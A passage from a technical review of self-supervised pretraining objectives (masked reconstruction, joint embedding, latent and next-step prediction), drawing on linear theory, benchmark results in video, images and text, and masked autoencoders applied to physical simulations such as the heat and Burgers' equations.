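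In photographs, the directions that explain most of the pixel variance are often not the most useful for classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained classifiers on small photographs reduced to the directions that explain 90 per cent of the variance, and the classifiers reached 45 per cent accuracy. Classifiers trained on the lowest-variance directions, which explain only 20 per cent of the variance, reached 55 per cent. The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew with resolution and the number of classes. They also trained pairs of autoencoders that reconstructed images equally well but differed widely in how well a classifier could use their representations. A low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether an encoder has kept the information a classifier needs.

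Simulations have no cluttered backgrounds and little noise, but a coefficient may explain very little of a field's variance. The heated ring makes this concrete, in another illustration worked out by hand. Suppose its temperature is

u(x, t) = a e^(−st) sin(kx), with s = νk²

and a dataset contains films from t = 0 to t = 1. The starting height a averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The decay rate s, which reveals ν, averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. For small variations, one film differs from the average film by

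δu ≈ (δa − t·δs) e^(−t) sin(kx)

Differences in starting height account for 99.3% of the variance between films, and differences in ν account for the other 0.7%. A linear encoder with one output would capture 99.7% of the total variance, but that output would contain almost no information about ν. With a second output, the encoder would capture the remaining 0.3%, and a probe could then recover ν exactly because the simulation contains no noise. In a laboratory recording, measurement noise might hide such a small signal.

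Even without noise, the second output would take a long time to learn. In a linear model, the number of gradient descent steps needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its variance, so the direction that reveals ν would take about 360 times as many steps as the one dominated by the starting height. Balestriero and LeCun give the same explanation for why masked autoencoders need long training on photographs.

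Reconstruction suits forecasting much better, because the quantity to predict is the field itself. In the same approximation, ν accounts for 14 per cent of the variance in the ring's temperature at t = 2 and half of it at t = 5. An encoder could therefore support good short-term forecasts while recording hardly anything about ν. The argument applies to both masked and next-step training, because both measure error in raw values. It counts against the premise that masking adds few assumptions, and it implies that masking can also neglect information that other tasks need.

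Linear theory can explain which features of the field an encoder keeps, but not how a deep network computes a coefficient from them. In the travelling wave with a random phase, for example, every film is as likely to occur as its negative, the same film with crests and troughs exchanged. The value at any point is then uncorrelated with the speed c, so a linear probe on a linear encoder can do no better than guess the average speed. The information about c is in products of values, such as the field at one point multiplied by the field further along a moment later. The theory's predictions about coefficients are therefore arguments by analogy unless the data resemble the ring.

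### What hiding values changes

Balestriero and LeCun also calculated the effect of corrupting the encoder's input. Adding Gaussian noise equally in all directions doesn't change how useful a linear encoder is for any task. Masking does, and their calculations predict that it helps with photographs of varied objects but mostly hurts with simple images of handwritten digits, whose high-variance directions already suited the task. The best patch size also depended on the dataset.

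Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, give a more detailed account. Their linear model predicts one value, y, from d others, x, after training on n examples in which

y = x·β + noise

The researchers hide each value with probability p, so y is the target in about pn examples. In a fraction p of those examples, each of the other values is replaced by zero. When many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, the model uses the smallest. The researchers then calculate its error on complete inputs as d and n grow large together.

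If the values in x are uncorrelated with one another, the error relative to always predicting zero is

(p + κ)γ / [(1 − p)(p − γ)] when γ < p

1 − p/γ + p(p + κ) / [(1 − p)(γ − p)] when γ > p

where γ = d/n and κ is the ratio of noise to signal. For γ = 2 and no noise, the best masking ratio is about a quarter, and the error is still 92 per cent of what predicting zero would give. Masking can't achieve much here because the visible values contain no information about the hidden ones.

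Dong and colleagues conclude that masking helps only when γ > p, which means that the model has more weights than training targets. Otherwise, they say, the error rises steadily with the masking ratio, but their formula shows a dip first. With γ = 0.1 and no noise, the error falls from 0.25 at a ratio of 20 per cent to 0.21 at 30 per cent before rising again. A higher ratio also supplies more training targets, so their analysis does not fully separate the effect of hiding inputs from that of having more training data.

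Masking becomes useful when many values vary together. Dong and colleagues add one shared direction v of strength δ, so that the covariance of the inputs is

Σ = I + δvvᵀ

It follows from their formulas that, with unlimited data and v spread over many inputs, masking multiplies the model's weight along v by

(1 + δ) / (1 + (1 − p)δ)

and leaves its weights in all other directions unchanged. The reason is simple enough. If the program hides three quarters of the inputs that carry v, the model has to rely more heavily on the rest. With limited data, choosing the smallest weights makes them too small, and masking corrects this for the shared direction. The correction is much larger for a strong direction than for a weak one:

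| Strength δ | 15% hidden | 75% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 3.14 | 5.50 |

A high masking ratio therefore favours features that are large and widely shared. Dong and colleagues found signs of this in real networks. As they raised the ratio, the representations of handwritten digits concentrated in fewer directions. The best ratio depended on the task and the size of the network, rising from 60 to 80 per cent as they widened a small convolutional network, so they proposed drawing the ratio at random for each training step. This barely changed accuracy on photographs (82.00 per cent against 81.97) but raised the average score on a set of single-cell biology tasks from 0.667 to 0.697.

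Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) reach a compatible conclusion from different assumptions in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*. They model data as generated by hidden causes arranged in levels, and prove that a masked autoencoder can identify some of those causes. The masking ratio and patch size determine which ones.

Some of the assumptions in Dong's model suit physics. Temperature and pressure vary smoothly, so a visible value carries information about its hidden neighbours, and simulations add little noise. But the model also assumes independent training examples, and snapshots of one trajectory are not independent. For the ring, a high masking ratio under the model strengthens the starting height far more than ν, so estimating coefficients should require a lower ratio than forecasting. The time gap has the opposite effect, because hiding more of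 a film makes an error in a coefficient matter more. Neither theory establishes which effect is larger.

Changing the masking ratio changes which features the model tends to learn, which weakens the premise that masking adds few assumptions. The theory also gives no reason to prefer masking to next-step prediction, because Dong and colleagues exclude sequential prediction from their theoretical model and expect it to behave differently.

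### The positive pairs that masking creates

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, argue that masking implicitly creates positive pairs like those in similarity-based training, although nobody selects them. If two photographs of different cars look the same in the hidden part, the network has to produce the same answer from both visible parts, so training pushes its outputs for those parts together, as it would for a positive pair.

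Let h be the encoder and decoder together, and let x₁ and x₁⁺ be two visible parts that share a hidden part. Zhang and colleagues prove that

masked loss ≥ −½ · average of h(x₁)·h(x₁⁺) − ε + constant

If the outputs have a fixed length, and the decoder could rebuild an image to within an error ε given a suitable encoder, then a low masked loss requires similar outputs for positive pairs. But a network can give such pairs similar outputs and still reconstruct badly. An encoder that collapses to one constant output cannot reach a low masked loss, because its error is at least the variance of the hidden parts.

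In their experiments, a probe on a frozen masked autoencoder classified 61.2 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with 17.4 per cent when the researchers trained the same design without masks. The masked representation still used fewer directions than it could have. The researchers then added a penalty, borrowed from similarity-based training, that pushed unrelated images apart. This raised the probe's score to 67.5 per cent but hardly changed accuracy after fine-tuning.

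In physics, the shape of the mask determines which films share a target and so form a pair. Suppose one ring has a starting height of 1 and a decay rate of 1, and another has a starting height of 1.105 and a decay rate of 1.1. Both have a height of 0.368 at t = 1. If the mask hides only this last snapshot, the two films have the same target, and training pushes the network's outputs for them together even though ν differs. If the mask also hides patches from earlier times, the targets differ, because the second ring's peak is about 5 per cent higher at t = 0.5.

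This result favours scattered masks over next-step prediction for estimating coefficients, which supports the premise that rival objectives miss useful information. The support is limited because the result concerns the decoder's output. Zhang and colleagues extend it to the encoder by assuming that the decoder stretches or shrinks distances by at most a fixed factor. A next-step encoder might also retain ν as a by-product of predicting the next snapshot.

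Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of a classifier that uses the representation. The bound is useful only if masking links many samples of the same class through shared hidden parts. Photographs of cars may come close to meeting this condition because tyres look alike. In a deterministic simulation, two films that agree on three quarters of their values are nearly always the same film, so masking links few films and the bound guarantees little for physics. The theorem also suggests that masking is more like a form of similarity-based training, in which the mask determines the pairs, than an alternative to it.

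### When irrelevant features are strong

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compare joint-embedding and reconstruction objectives. In their linear model, some components of the data matter for the task and others are irrelevant. They add noise to each sample before training, and part of this noise imitates the irrelevant components. The strength of that part is α, where α = 1 matches the irrelevant components' natural variation. They ask how large α must be before the encoder ignores those components.

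For one relevant component of variance r, one irrelevant component of variance q, and added general noise of variance θ in both, their thresholds with unlimited data reduce to

reconstruction: α² > (q/r)(1 + θ/r) − θ/q − 1

joint embedding: α² > θ/r − θ/q

Joint embedding here means training that compares representations, including invariance training. It has the lower threshold exactly when q > r, so it is the safer choice when the irrelevant feature varies more than the relevant one. Reconstruction is safer when the irrelevant feature varies less. Unlike in supervised learning, more data does not remove the need to meet the threshold.

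Van Assel and colleagues tested the prediction on photographs with increasing blur, noise and pixelation. Between the mildest and most severe damage, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while two joint-embedding networks lost 10.5 and 12.4 per cent. One of those two networks also had a different architecture, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

A clean simulation does not necessarily favour reconstruction, because which features are irrelevant depends on the task. The starting height of the ring dominates the variance but is irrelevant to estimating ν. Treating the two main directions in the ring's data as the two components, which is only approximately right, gives q/r ≈ 360. With no general noise, reconstruction would ignore the starting height only if the researchers varied it by about 19 times its natural spread, whereas joint embedding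 would ignore it if they varied it by any amount.

The heat equation is linear, so we can supply that variation by multiplying a whole film by a constant, which gives another valid solution with the same ν. An encoder trained to treat the two films alike has to ignore the height. But this method relies on knowing the equation, and it would be wrong for Burgers' equation, where taller waves move faster. Joint embedding does better here because it has a better assumption, which counts against the premise that fewer assumptions make a representation more widely useful.

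The conclusion reverses for forecasting. The starting height is now relevant, because an encoder that ignores it can't predict the temperature. Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and little is known about suitable augmentations, which describes forecasting from clean simulations quite well. To that extent, their theorem supports the case for masking, including the premise that rival objectives discard information, but it supports next-step prediction equally.

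### Why latent prediction finds constants

Latent prediction needs no hand-made changes to the data, because time supplies the variation. Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, explain why JEPAs trained on time series often group them by type of dynamics. They use the Koopman operator, which acts on measurements of a system instead of on its state. For any measurement f,

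Kf(x) = the average of f one step later, given that the system is at x now

The operator is linear even if the system isn't. A measurement that never changes along a trajectory satisfies Kf = f.

The researchers assume a finite number of regimes that a system never leaves, a linear predictor M, and a target encoder almost identical to the encoder under training. The loss then splits in two:

L = average of ‖Mf(x) − Kf(x)‖² + average of ‖Kf(x) − f(x_next)‖²

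The first term measures how far the prediction is from the expected next representation, and the second measures how unpredictable that representation is. Both terms are zero if the encoder outputs only the regime label and M leaves its input unchanged, because the label is the same at the next step.

In a test on 18 kinds of artificial signal, the group clustered the representations and measured how often the members of a cluster came from the same kind of signal. The score was 65 per cent for a JEPA and 39 per cent for a plain autoencoder with the same encoder design. The autoencoder was not masked, so the result does not directly test masking. When M started as the identity, it stayed within about 2 per cent of it. When M started from random values, the loss fell just as low, but the regimes were mixed across the outputs.

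This account applies to coefficients because they stay constant within a simulation. They vary continuously between simulations, which violates the assumption of finitely many regimes, but a single output equal to ν still satisfies Kf = f. The theory therefore predicts that latent prediction can retain coefficients even when they explain little of the variance. It does not predict this for masked reconstruction.

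The prediction is weaker than it looks, because the loss is also zero for a collapsed encoder, or for one that records another constant, such as the total heat in the ring or the energy of a frictionless pendulum. The theory also assumes that the statistics of the data do not change over time. A ring that starts with hot spots and settles to one temperature violates this assumption, and once it has settled, ν cannot be inferred from the data.

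The absence of noise in simulations adds a further difficulty. If the current window determines the future exactly, then Kf(x) = f(x_next) for *every* encoder, and the second term of the loss is always zero. The loss then no longer favours constants for being more predictable, and any remaining preference comes from the limit on the predictor. A predictor that must stay close to the identity favours quantities that hardly change, whereas a flexible one can also follow quantities that change regularly.

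In the travelling-wave example, if all waves have the same speed, their phase advances by a fixed angle at each step, and a linear predictor can follow it. If speeds differ, the angle depends on the speed c, and no single matrix applied to the sine and cosine of the phase works for every wave. A simple predictor then pushes the encoder towards c and away from the phase, which should make c easier to read out but forecasts worse. A more flexible predictor could multiply c by the elapsed time to get the change in phase, so the encoder could keep both, but the loss would no longer favour c.

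## Evidence from video, images and language

Theory can predict which features an objective favours, but not how much this matters in a large network trained on real data. The largest experiments on that question use video, photographs and text. The earliest is the video study behind the original claim.

### The 2022 video experiments

Feichtenhofer and colleagues worked mainly with Kinetics-400, which has about 240,000 training clips of 400 kinds of human action. A large vision transformer trained from scratch on the labels alone classified 71.4 per cent of new clips correctly. The same transformer reached 84.4 per cent when the researchers first pretrained it by masking on the same clips and then fine-tuned it on the labels. On photographs, masked pretraining had added only about 3 points. Pretraining and fine-tuning together also took less time than training from scratch, 52 hours on 128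 processors compared with 65.

The study's transfer results are better evidence of generality than its gain over no pretraining. After fine-tuning on Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a collection of clips in which frame order matters, the encoder pretrained by masking on Kinetics reached 72.1 per cent accuracy, while one pretrained on the Kinetics action labels reached 55.7 per cent. This gap is the study's best support for the idea that a narrow task, in this case naming actions, teaches a network only what that task requires. However, the study has no matched comparison with similarity-based training, latent prediction or next-step prediction.

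It does compare shapes of mask:

| What the mask hides | Share hidden | Accuracy on Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 90% | 84.4% |
| The same positions in every frame | 90% | 83.5% |
| Large blocks of space and time | 75% | 83.2% |
| Whole time steps | 75% | 79.1% |
| Whole time steps | 87.5% | 75.4% |

Each patch spans two frames, so a 16-frame clip has eight time steps. Hiding 87.5 per cent of the time steps leaves one, and the network has to reconstruct the other seven in full. This resembles predicting future frames, except that some of the missing frames come before the visible ones.

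Task difficulty explains at least part of why the mask that ignores space and time does best in the table and the one most like forecasting does worst. The last two rows use the same shape of mask, yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points when the researchers hid one more time step, and that loss must come from the harder task. Feichtenhofer and colleagues themselves suggest that frame prediction may be "overly difficult" in their setting. They sampled every fourth frame of the original video, so the farthest hidden step can be 56 frames away, or about two seconds. The physics models of McCabe and colleagues had a much easier task, using 16 snapshots to predict one. The table has no row that hides only the last of the eight steps, which would be a fairer stand-in for next-step prediction.

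Other masks can work better than random ones. *AdaMAE* (Bandara, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared masks on SSv2 with a smaller transformer. Hiding whole frames again did badly, at 61.5 per cent, but hiding the same positions in every frame (69.3) beat hiding random patches (68.3). The best result, 70.0 per cent, came from a small extra network that learned which patches to leave visible. It mostly chose regions with a lot of movement, where reconstruction errors were large.

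With photographs, the choice of mask can matter far more. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares hiding single patches with hiding squares of two by two patches, with 75 per cent of the image masked in both cases. The squares raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 19 points when each image was classified by its nearest neighbours in the frozen representation. They also reduced the error in estimating depth by 16 per cent. The researchers explain that single missing patches are too easy to copy from the patches around them, while squares of eight by eight patches are too hard to predict and gave poor results.

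Latent prediction is just as sensitive to the choice of mask. *PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) replaced one large block of target patches with the same number of scattered ones, and a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 72.1 to 50.2 per cent. Random scattered masks work well on Kinetics but badly here, so a mask isn't unbiased just because it is random. These results are strong evidence against the premise that masking adds few assumptions of its own.

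### Recognition and geometry at scale

Since 2022, researchers have made masked autoencoders much larger, and the results now depend heavily on the kind of task. In *Scaling 4D Representations*, Carreira, Gokay and colleagues (2024) trained masked autoencoders with between 20 million and 22 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 170 million web videos. They froze these and several rival encoders, and trained the same kind of small readout network on each. Some tasks concerned geometry and motion, such as working out how the camera moved, tracking points through a clip and estimating depth, while others involved naming an action.

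| Encoder and size | Camera error (lower is better) | Point tracking | Depth error (lower is better) | Actions, SSv2 | Actions, Kinetics-700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pixels, Carreira and colleagues, 0.6 billion | 0.29 | 81.8 | 0.114 | 60.0 | 47.5 |
| Masked pixels, VideoMAE, 0.6 billion | 0.30 | 77.1 | 0.103 | 64.2 | 54.5 |
| Latent prediction, V-JEPA, 0.6 billion | 0.34 | 78.0 | 0.102 | 68.9 | 57.0 |
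| Masked pixels, Carreira and colleagues, 22 billion | 0.24 | 83.4 | 0.084 | 68.2 | 58.0 |

At equal size, both masked autoencoders estimated the camera's movement better than V-JEPA, the forerunner of V-JEPA 2, but were worse at recognizing actions. None of these three models was consistently best at tracking and depth estimation. The 22-billion-parameter model was best at all the geometric tasks, but it needed about 34 times as many parameters as V-JEPA to nearly match V-JEPA's performance on SSv2. The encoders were also trained on different video datasets, so the training objective may not explain all of these differences.

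Results on still images are similarly split. Yang and colleagues pretrained a masked autoencoder on two billion web images and compared a compressed version of it with DINOv3, a leading similarity-based image encoder. With both encoders frozen, the masked one had a lower error in estimating indoor depth (0.268 against 0.320) and was better at reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from two views. The two performed about equally well at dividing an image into labelled regions. DINOv3 was better at classifying ImageNet photographs with a linear probe, though its training data included ImageNet images.

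The size of the lead in depth estimation depends on the probe. With a linear regression probe, Yang and colleagues measured errors of 0.366 for their encoder and 0.559 for DINOv3. But *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.352 for the same DINOv3 model on the same dataset, using its own linear probe. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the encoder and dataset are the same.

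Yang and colleagues defend pixel reconstruction in much the same terms as the original claim. They say it introduces less human bias, because people decide only which images to capture and not which features the network should emphasise. In their own results, however, the choice of images had a large effect. Pretraining on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs gave 77.2 per cent accuracy in nearest-neighbour classification and a depth error of 0.395. With the same method and the same amount of training, their two billion web images gave 59.5 per cent and 0.321, so the change of data made the encoder worse at recognition and better at geometry. They had also filtered the web images to favour those that are hard to reconstruct and to remove those with little variety of colour. Without this filtering, the depth error was 0.351, so a good part of the improvement in depth came from human choices about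 the data.

Yao and colleagues tested the newer latent-prediction models under one protocol. V-JEPA 2 and its 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, both scored about 75 per cent on SSv2, compared with 63.1 for DINOv3, which learned only from still images. On ImageNet, DINOv3 led with 88.2 per cent, against 84.6 and 83.7 for the two V-JEPA models. V-JEPA 2 estimated depth poorly, with an error of 0.642, but V-JEPA 2.1 reduced this to 0.350, level with DINOv3. Models trained by latent prediction can evidently retain spatial detail.

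V-JEPA 2 probably also recognises motion better than the largest masked autoencoder, with about a twentieth of its 22 billion parameters. It leads by seven points on SSv2, but the two models were tested under different protocols. That difference seems to account for roughly two or three of those points, since the original V-JEPA scored 68.9 per cent in Carreira's tests and 71.4 in Yao's.

### Masked and next-frame prediction with matched data

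None of these comparisons isolates the direction of prediction. Yao and colleagues isolated it in October 2026 with a method that predicts the representation of the next video frame from earlier frames. The target representation comes from a frozen DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. A small decoder also reconstructs the frame's pixels to help the encoder keep spatial detail. Still images have no next frame, so the researchers show the network a series of growing crops and have it predict each newly revealed region.

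For the controlled comparison, they trained their method and V-JEPA 2.1's masked prediction with the same encoder size, the same images and videos, the same number of training steps and the same frozen DINOv2 targets. Next-frame prediction won on all three tests. Other experiments in the same work, also with an encoder of that size and the same number of steps, show what the win depends on:

| Training | Photographs (ImageNet) | Motion (SSv2) | Labelling regions (ADE20K) |
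|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, DINOv2 targets | 82.7 | 70.6 | 41.5 |
| Next-frame, DINOv2 targets | 84.5 | 72.3 | 45.1 |
| The same without the pixel decoder | 84.3 | 72.0 | 42.8 |
| Next-frame on video, masking on images | 81.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| Masked, moving-average targets | 81.8 | 72.0 | 38.4 |
| Next-frame, moving-average targets | 81.0 | 67.5 | 35.3 |
| Next-frame, pixel targets | 75.8 | 56.1 | 24.1 |

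The advantage is real but depends on the training setup. Without the pixel decoder, which the masked model doesn't have, the lead in labelling regions shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.3. If the method keeps next-frame prediction for video but uses masking for still images, it falls behind the fully masked model on every test, so much of the gain seems to come from the growing crops. When the targets come from a moving average of the encoder itself, as they usually do in JEPAs, masked prediction does better on every test, with a lead of 4.5 points on SSv2.

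Changing the target has a larger effect than changing the direction of prediction. Replacing pixels with DINOv2's representation raised the next-frame model's score on SSv2 by 16 points. The new target carries over whatever DINOv2 learned to emphasise, so the best recipe in the table is far from assumption-free. Yao and colleagues also hide parts of the past frames, so the two objectives partly overlap.

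At full scale, their method did particularly well at predicting the action that begins one second after a kitchen video stops, scoring 45.5 to V-JEPA 2.1's 38.4. The score for the object involved rose by 11.4 points but the verb score by only 2.1, so much of the gain more likely comes from better object recognition than from a better grasp of how events unfold, which they suggest next-frame training provides.

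This comparison tests the original claim only indirectly, because both matched models predict representations and there is no model that predicts masked pixels. It does weaken the assumption that predicting forwards in time is a narrow task and so must produce a less useful encoder. With suitable targets, forward prediction can match or beat masking even at recognising still photographs.

### Masked and left-to-right training on text

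In language, next-step prediction means predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compared this left-to-right training with masking in 38 models of up to a billion parameters. The main models all had the same architecture and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

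After fine-tuning, the masked models generally did better than the left-to-right models. They had a clear lead in classifying texts and their largest lead in answering questions. Their lead in document retrieval shrank as the models grew. The left-to-right models were as good, and sometimes better, at labelling individual words, for instance as names of people or places. The left-to-right models also learned faster, leading on classification and question answering for roughly the first quarter of training and on retrieval for about half of it.

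Part of the masked models' lead may come from being pretrained with context on both sides of a word. A left-to-right model can use only earlier words during pretraining, but in fine-tuning every model could use the words on both sides, which only the masked models had been trained to do. The experiment therefore changes the available context along with the pretraining objective.

Training on both left-to-right prediction and masking gave the best results. Models that spent the first quarter of their training steps on left-to-right prediction and the rest on masking reliably beat models that used only masking. The best masking ratio varied with the task and model size, as it had in vision.

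Those models had plenty of text. Physics datasets are small, so a closer parallel comes from Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. They trained 100 left-to-right models and 100 masked diffusion models on small collections of text that the models read many times over. Masked diffusion is a form of masked training that can also generate text. For each passage, the program draws a masking ratio r at random between 0 and 1, hides that share of the tokens and trains the network on

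L = −(1/r) Σ_{i hidden} log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token xᵢ. Dividing by r stops heavily masked passages from dominating the loss.

With 100 million tokens of text, the left-to-right models reached their best loss on new text, 3.71, after 50 passes through the data, and then began to overfit. The masked models were still improving after 500 passes, when their loss was 3.55, but they needed much more computation. With only one pass and a model size suited to that, the masked models had a loss of 10.65, against 7.07 for the left-to-right models. Each time the amount of text doubles, the computation at which masking overtakes left-to-right training grows by a factor of about 4.5.

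Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute masking's advantage to variety, since each new mask turns the same passage into a different prediction task. To test this, they trained left-to-right models on text in its normal order and in 15 fixed shuffled orders. These models' loss came close to that of masked diffusion. If they are right, next-step prediction can gain much of the same benefit when researchers vary its task.

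Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that hiding tokens works as regularisation, a general term for measures that prevent overfitting. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over three billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six language tests:

| Training | Average accuracy |
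|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 46.8% |
| Left-to-right with randomly hidden input tokens | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
| Left-to-right with a stronger penalty on large weights | 50.0% |
| Left-to-right with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units in the network during training, helped the left-to-right model more than twice as much as hiding tokens did. Gao and colleagues report the dropout result only for left-to-right training, so masked diffusion might improve with it too.

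The groups disagree about whether hiding input tokens helps a left-to-right model. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no improvement from it. But they used the usual small penalty on large weights, which Gao and colleagues found too weak to prevent overfitting. They also didn't report trying the kind of dropout that worked best, so their left-to-right models may have been weaker than necessary. Gao's explanation fits the linear theory of Dong and colleagues, in which masking helps mainly when a model has more weights than training targets.

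### What carries over to physical fields

The findings on scarce text seem the most relevant to physics, because physics researchers also train models for many passes over small datasets. If masking's advantage comes from regularisation or from a greater variety of tasks, it could well appear in physics too. In that case, a fair experiment should strongly regularise the next-step model and train it to predict across a range of time gaps.

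Prabhudesai and colleagues recommend left-to-right training when computation is scarce and masked diffusion when data are scarce. In simulated physics, these two kinds of scarcity are not fully separate, because computation produces the data. For the heated ring, a researcher can run the solver again instead of making 500 passes over old solutions. Reusing data makes much more sense for the red supergiant, which takes a great deal of computation to simulate.

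Reordering is less promising. A sentence can be predicted in any order with some success, but heat flow is easy to predict forwards and nearly impossible to reverse. If the ring's main temperature wave decays at a rate of 1, a finer wave with three times as many crests decays nine times as fast. At t = 1, only e⁻⁹ of the finer wave remains, or about one part in 8,100. To recover its starting height, a network would have to multiply the remaining height by 8,100, along with any error. Masks that hide the beginning of a film and show the end would often require this kind of recovery. Waves without friction can be predicted equally well in both directions, so the best mask should depend on the equation.

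The poor result for hiding whole frames of video does not transfer directly to deterministic simulations. Predicting frames can be too hard in a video of people, because many different things could happen in the next two seconds. In a deterministic simulation, the current state determines the next one, and predicting it over a short time step can be too easy, as it was for the travelling wave.

The split between geometry and recognition may have a counterpart in physics. Forecasting, like estimating depth, requires a value at every point, whereas estimating viscosity, like naming an action, requires one answer for a whole video. If so, masked reconstruction should do better at forecasting and latent prediction at estimating coefficients such as viscosity. Qu and colleagues found this pattern for coefficients. The analogy is loose, though, because an action is usually still recognisable in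 a blurred video, while the evidence for a fluid's viscosity may lie in the finest details of the flow.

Physics also has no established equivalent of DINOv2 to supply prediction targets, and next-frame video prediction did badly when the targets were raw pixels. That may matter less for simulations, where the goal is often to predict the raw values.

Scale is the hardest part of the vision results to reproduce. When Carreira and colleagues pretrained their four-billion-parameter model on a billion clips instead of 250 million, its camera error fell from 0.35 to 0.27 and its depth error fell by about a third. Zhou and Barati Farimani's datasets were tiny by comparison, so the gains masked autoencoders make from enormous datasets are a poor guide to how they will perform on PDEs.

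## Masked pretraining on partial differential equations

Zhou and Barati Farimani ran the first tests of the claim on physical systems. Their one-dimensional encoder learned from a single family of equations, called KdV-Burgers:

∂u/∂t + α u ∂u/∂x − β ∂²u/∂x² + γ ∂³u/∂x³ = δ(t, x)

The coefficient α makes taller parts of a wave travel faster, β smooths the wave as diffusion does, and γ makes long and short waves travel at different speeds. The term δ on the right is a random driving force. Without α and γ, this is the heat equation, and with only α, it is the frictionless form of Burgers' equation. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations on a ring and drew new coefficients for each.

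The one-dimensional encoder received 20 snapshots of 100 points each, cut into 80 patches. The researchers hid 75 per cent of the patches, leaving 20. For a separate two-dimensional encoder, they mixed 12,288 simulations of the heat, advection and Burgers' equations and hid 90 per cent of each simulation, leaving about 102 of 1,024 patches. Pretraining took about 6 hours in one dimension and 24 in two, each on a single graphics processor. They then used the encoders to estimate coefficients and other properties, and to help a second network make forecasts and sharpen coarse fields.

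### Reading out the coefficients

For the first use, Zhou and Barati Farimani had 2,000 labelled simulations for each one-dimensional equation and 1,024 for each two-dimensional one. They compared a frozen encoder with a small trained head, a fine-tuned encoder, and the same network trained from random weights on the labels. Estimating a coefficient is a new task for an encoder pretrained only to fill in patches, so every row below tests generality across tasks. The second column lists what else was new. Errors are in hundredths, and their scale differs between equations, so they can be compared only within a row.

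| Equation | What else is new | From random weights | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KdV-Burgers, 1D | Coefficients | 3.454 | 1.334 | 0.905 |
| Heat, 1D | Coefficients | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.505 |
| Advection, 1D | Equation | 0.241 | 0.551 | 0.244 |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, 1D | Equation | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.156 |
| Heat, 2D | Coefficients | 0.84 | 2.32 | 0.62 |
| Advection, 2D | Coefficients | 5.06 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
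| Burgers, 2D | Coefficients | 6.82 | 6.06 | 4.09 |
| Navier-Stokes, 2D | Equation | 7.48 | 7.09 | 5.94 |

The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation describes an unsteady flame front, and the Navier-Stokes equations describe fluid flow.

The one-dimensional heat result is better evidence for the claim than it looks, because more than half of the test range lay outside the pretraining range. The test drew ν from 0.1 to 0.8, while the matching coefficient in pretraining never exceeded 0.4. The frozen encoder still beat a network trained on the labels. After fine-tuning, the pretrained encoder beat the one trained from random weights on six of the eight equations and roughly tied on both versions of advection.

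Much of the large gap on KdV-Burgers comes from a weak baseline. A small convolutional network trained on the same labels had an error of 1.835, and the frozen encoder's lead over it is about three quarters smaller. The study also didn't test a frozen encoder with random weights, so the table doesn't show how well a trained head could do with an untrained encoder.

In two dimensions, the frozen encoder lost on two of the three equations it had seen in pretraining, and its error on the heat equation was nearly three times as large. A rough calculation from the simulation settings counts against one possible explanation from the theory of reconstruction, that the encoder neglects coefficients that explain little of a field's variance. Within the encoder's input window, diffusion removes at most about a sixth of a wave's height in the one-dimensional heat data and up to two thirds in the two-dimensional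 data. The diffusion coefficient ν therefore has a weaker effect in one dimension, yet the frozen encoder did well there.

Zhou and Barati Farimani suggest that the speed of an advected wave is simple enough for a network to learn quickly from labels. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why an encoder with a general representation would have more than twice the error.

### Unseen boundaries and unseen flows

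All the one-dimensional pretraining data came from rings. To see how the encoder handles other boundaries, the researchers projected its representations into two dimensions. Simulations of heat on a ring formed a separate group, but simulations of rods with ends at a fixed temperature and rods with insulated ends were mixed together. The ring simulations also had a driving force and the rod simulations had none, so the encoder may have separated them by the force instead of the boundary.

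A map of this kind can fail to show information that a trained head can extract. Trained with labels, the head on the frozen encoder gave the right boundary condition an average probability of about 99.99 per cent. The representation therefore contained the difference between the two kinds of rod, though not prominently. The network trained from random weights gave the right condition an even higher probability.

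Reconstruction without further training is a harder test, and the encoder and decoder mostly failed it on systems they had not seen in training. They captured faint trends in one-dimensional advection and the flame equation, did poorly on waves reflecting from walls, and could not reconstruct Navier-Stokes flow at all. Some of the difficulty comes from the physics itself. A larger masked model trained directly on rising smoke recovered the overall motion but still lost many of the eddies.

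### Helping a forecast

For forecasting, a solver network makes the predictions, with extra input from the pretrained encoder. One solver was a Fourier neural operator, a network that processes a field as a sum of waves. The table gives its total error over each two-dimensional forecast, for different sources of extra input. The random encoder has the same design as the masked one and trains together with the solver.

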